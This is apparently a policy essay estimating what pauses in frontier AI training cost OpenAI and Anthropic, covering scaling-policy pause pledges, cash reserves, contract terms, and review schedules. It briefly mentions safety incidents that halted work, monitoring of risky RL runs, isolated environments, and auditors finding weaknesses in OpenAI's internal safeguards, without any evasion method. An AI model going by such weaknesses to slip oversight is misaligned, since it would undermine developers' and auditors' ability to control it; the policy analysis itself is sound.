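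Only the lengths of the pauses are factual. The number of accelerators is an assumption, and the true number must have differed a lot between cases. A two-week pause in RL on several models could easily have affected three clusters of this size, which would triple the cost in the first row.

The figure in the row for Anthropic's RL environments is probably too high. If the suspended environments had accounted for a fifth of the cluster's work and nothing had replaced them, the idle machines would have cost $1.4 million a day, or $30–40 million over three to four weeks. If the run switched to other environments, hardly any machines would have been idle.

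The table's estimate for the September halt, by contrast, is almost certainly too low, because the halt covered a whole class of work at a company that spends about $70 million a day on research computing. During a ban on tool use, other work plausibly recovers 15% to 56% of the cost. The 11 days cost about $115 million if the halt affected only a quarter of the research fleet and other work recovered 56%, or about $775 million if it affected the whole fleet and other work recovered 15%. This was probably the most expensive of the pauses, though it was one of the shortest.

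The lowest figure for the pretraining delay is the most believable because Anthropic had notice, its workloads share the same capacity, and other research continued. The cost could be lower than $45 million if Anthropic had not yet reserved a cluster for the run.

Neither company appears to have published a figure to compare with these. Anthropic's August post gives no cost. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Even a sum might not have shown the cost of waiting alone, because OpenAI was describing the cost of meeting new security standards, which also required a lot of engineering.

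Amodei called some delays costly, but in Scripps News's account he was referring to delays in launching models, both within the company and to customers. The formula doesn't include the revenue lost to such delays. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and he may be right that this matters more than the rent. Leaving a reference cluster idle for six weeks would cost less than two days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

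Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. A large index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause.

### Promises to plan for a pause

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. It also promised to prepare for a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, Anthropic would work on the missing safeguards while its partners kept access to models that had already passed its safety tests.

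The policy was sensible about revenue, because a developer that keeps selling its existing models can keep paying for its computers. But it did not specify how long the pause would last or how much money to hold, so an outsider could not have checked whether Anthropic was keeping the promise. The October 2024 revision added procedures and practice exercises for pausing training, though it seems to have dropped the sentence about finances.

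Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause. The company had previously pledged to stop training if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe.

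That argument concerns competitors, not the price of idle machines. Anthropic still paused some RL in the summer and delayed pretraining in the autumn, both unilaterally. Zvi concluded from the October share filing that Anthropic would not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry did too. The six-week delay is at least a partial exception, but Anthropic chose it and can end it at any time. The 2023 promise would have given the company less choice.

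OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have published any similar promise about their finances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. Some policies also specify who makes the decision, but a company could follow all of these rules without setting any money aside. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) compares the decision-making arrangements. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

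OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models OpenAI has deployed, mostly to outside users, so it is of limited relevance to a training run still in progress.

Google and Meta arguably need such a promise least, because their advertising revenue would continue through a pause. OpenAI needs it most, since it already depends on investors to cover its losses.

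### Cash reserves

A cash reserve makes a developer less likely to restart early for lack of money, though it doesn't reduce the cost of an idle cluster. Suppose a developer leaves a research fleet costing $70 million a day half used for six weeks. With idle staff and the restart, the pause costs about $1.7 billion. That is 1.3% of the $131 billion Anthropic held before its share sale. The sale raised a further $81.3 billion according to UA.News, or more than $100 billion according to the earlier report by Dina. For OpenAI, $1.7 billion is two weeks of forecast cash burn.

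Anthropic's cash is not a dedicated reserve. With no revenue, the cash it held before the share sale would last about 22 months at the rate of its commitments for the year to September 2027, but the payments are rising.

Losing revenue is a greater danger than paying for idle machines, so a reserve that covered only the machines would be too small. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its income depends largely on customer usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. If a six-week delay to a new model cut revenue by 10% for the same length of time, Anthropic would lose about $770 million at its third-quarter rate.

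### Flexible contract terms

Anthropic's most flexible published contract, with SpaceXAI, would not have helped in any of these pauses, because ending it takes 90 days' notice, longer than any of the pauses is known to have lasted. The supplier can also end the contract this way, so a developer that wants this flexibility risks losing machines it needs.

A right to suspend payments for a short period would suit a pause better. If a developer could hand back the reference cluster for up to 14 days a year, it would save $101 million in rent but lose the value of other work the machines could have done. With u at 0.5, the net saving is about $50 million. If the developer expects to use the right every second year, the right is worth $25 million a year, or about 1% of the annual rent. With u at 0.9, it is worth only 0.2%. A cloud company would probably charge more than that, since it would have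 to find another customer for two weeks or leave the machines idle.

A right to postpone delivery may be easier to negotiate, and it would suit a delay like Anthropic's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the company as expecting its last SpaceXAI capacity in December, in the middle of the delay. Postponing a delivery the size of the reference cluster by six weeks would save $302 million in rent. Anthropic would gain nothing from postponing if it had customers waiting for the machines, and the supplier would want compensation if it had already installed them.

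### Replacement work prepared in advance

Preparing other work probably saves more than either kind of contract clause. The developer can keep a list of experiments ready to run and adapt its customer service software to the research cluster's chips in advance.

OpenAI's experience suggests that secured environments matter even more. In August, many of its jobs had to wait until the company moved them to environments with stronger isolation. In a halt like September's, raising u from 0.15 to 0.56 across the whole research fleet would save about $316 million over 11 days. Even a developer that prepares well couldn't save all of that, because some jobs would be unsafe in any environment it could build. But it would have to do much of the security work anyway, so starting earlier adds fairly little cost.

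The objection to preparing for a pause is that a developer can't know which weakness will cause it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the RL runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had to extend it after July. Secured environments built for the last incident may not satisfy the people investigating the next one. Serving customers with older models is safer to prepare for, since it should remain possible under most kinds of pause.

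### Scheduled review points

A review date lets the developer choose replacement work of the right length. If a team knows that a cluster will be free until January, it can start a five-week training run. If the pause might end any day, the team will prefer short experiments or jobs it can easily interrupt.

Infrequent reviews can waste time, though. If the safeguards are ready on day 9 and the next review is on day 14, the reference cluster sits idle for five days unnecessarily, which costs $20 million with u at 0.5. OpenAI avoided some of this delay in the summer by clearing each job separately. A developer can also schedule a review before a run starts, when there is no unfinished work to save and the machines may already have other jobs. Anthropic in effect did this in the autumn.

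A date can also pressure staff to declare the safeguards ready too soon. OpenAI started its largest RL run on 28 August, and 23 days later it announced the broad halt after an incident. A second pause can therefore follow quickly, though the timing doesn't prove that the August decision was wrong.

Outside checks are one way to lower that risk. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. If verification kept the reference cluster waiting two more days, it would cost $8 million with u at 0.5. A second 11-day pause would cost $53 million, so the check would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a second pause by more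 than 15 percentage points.
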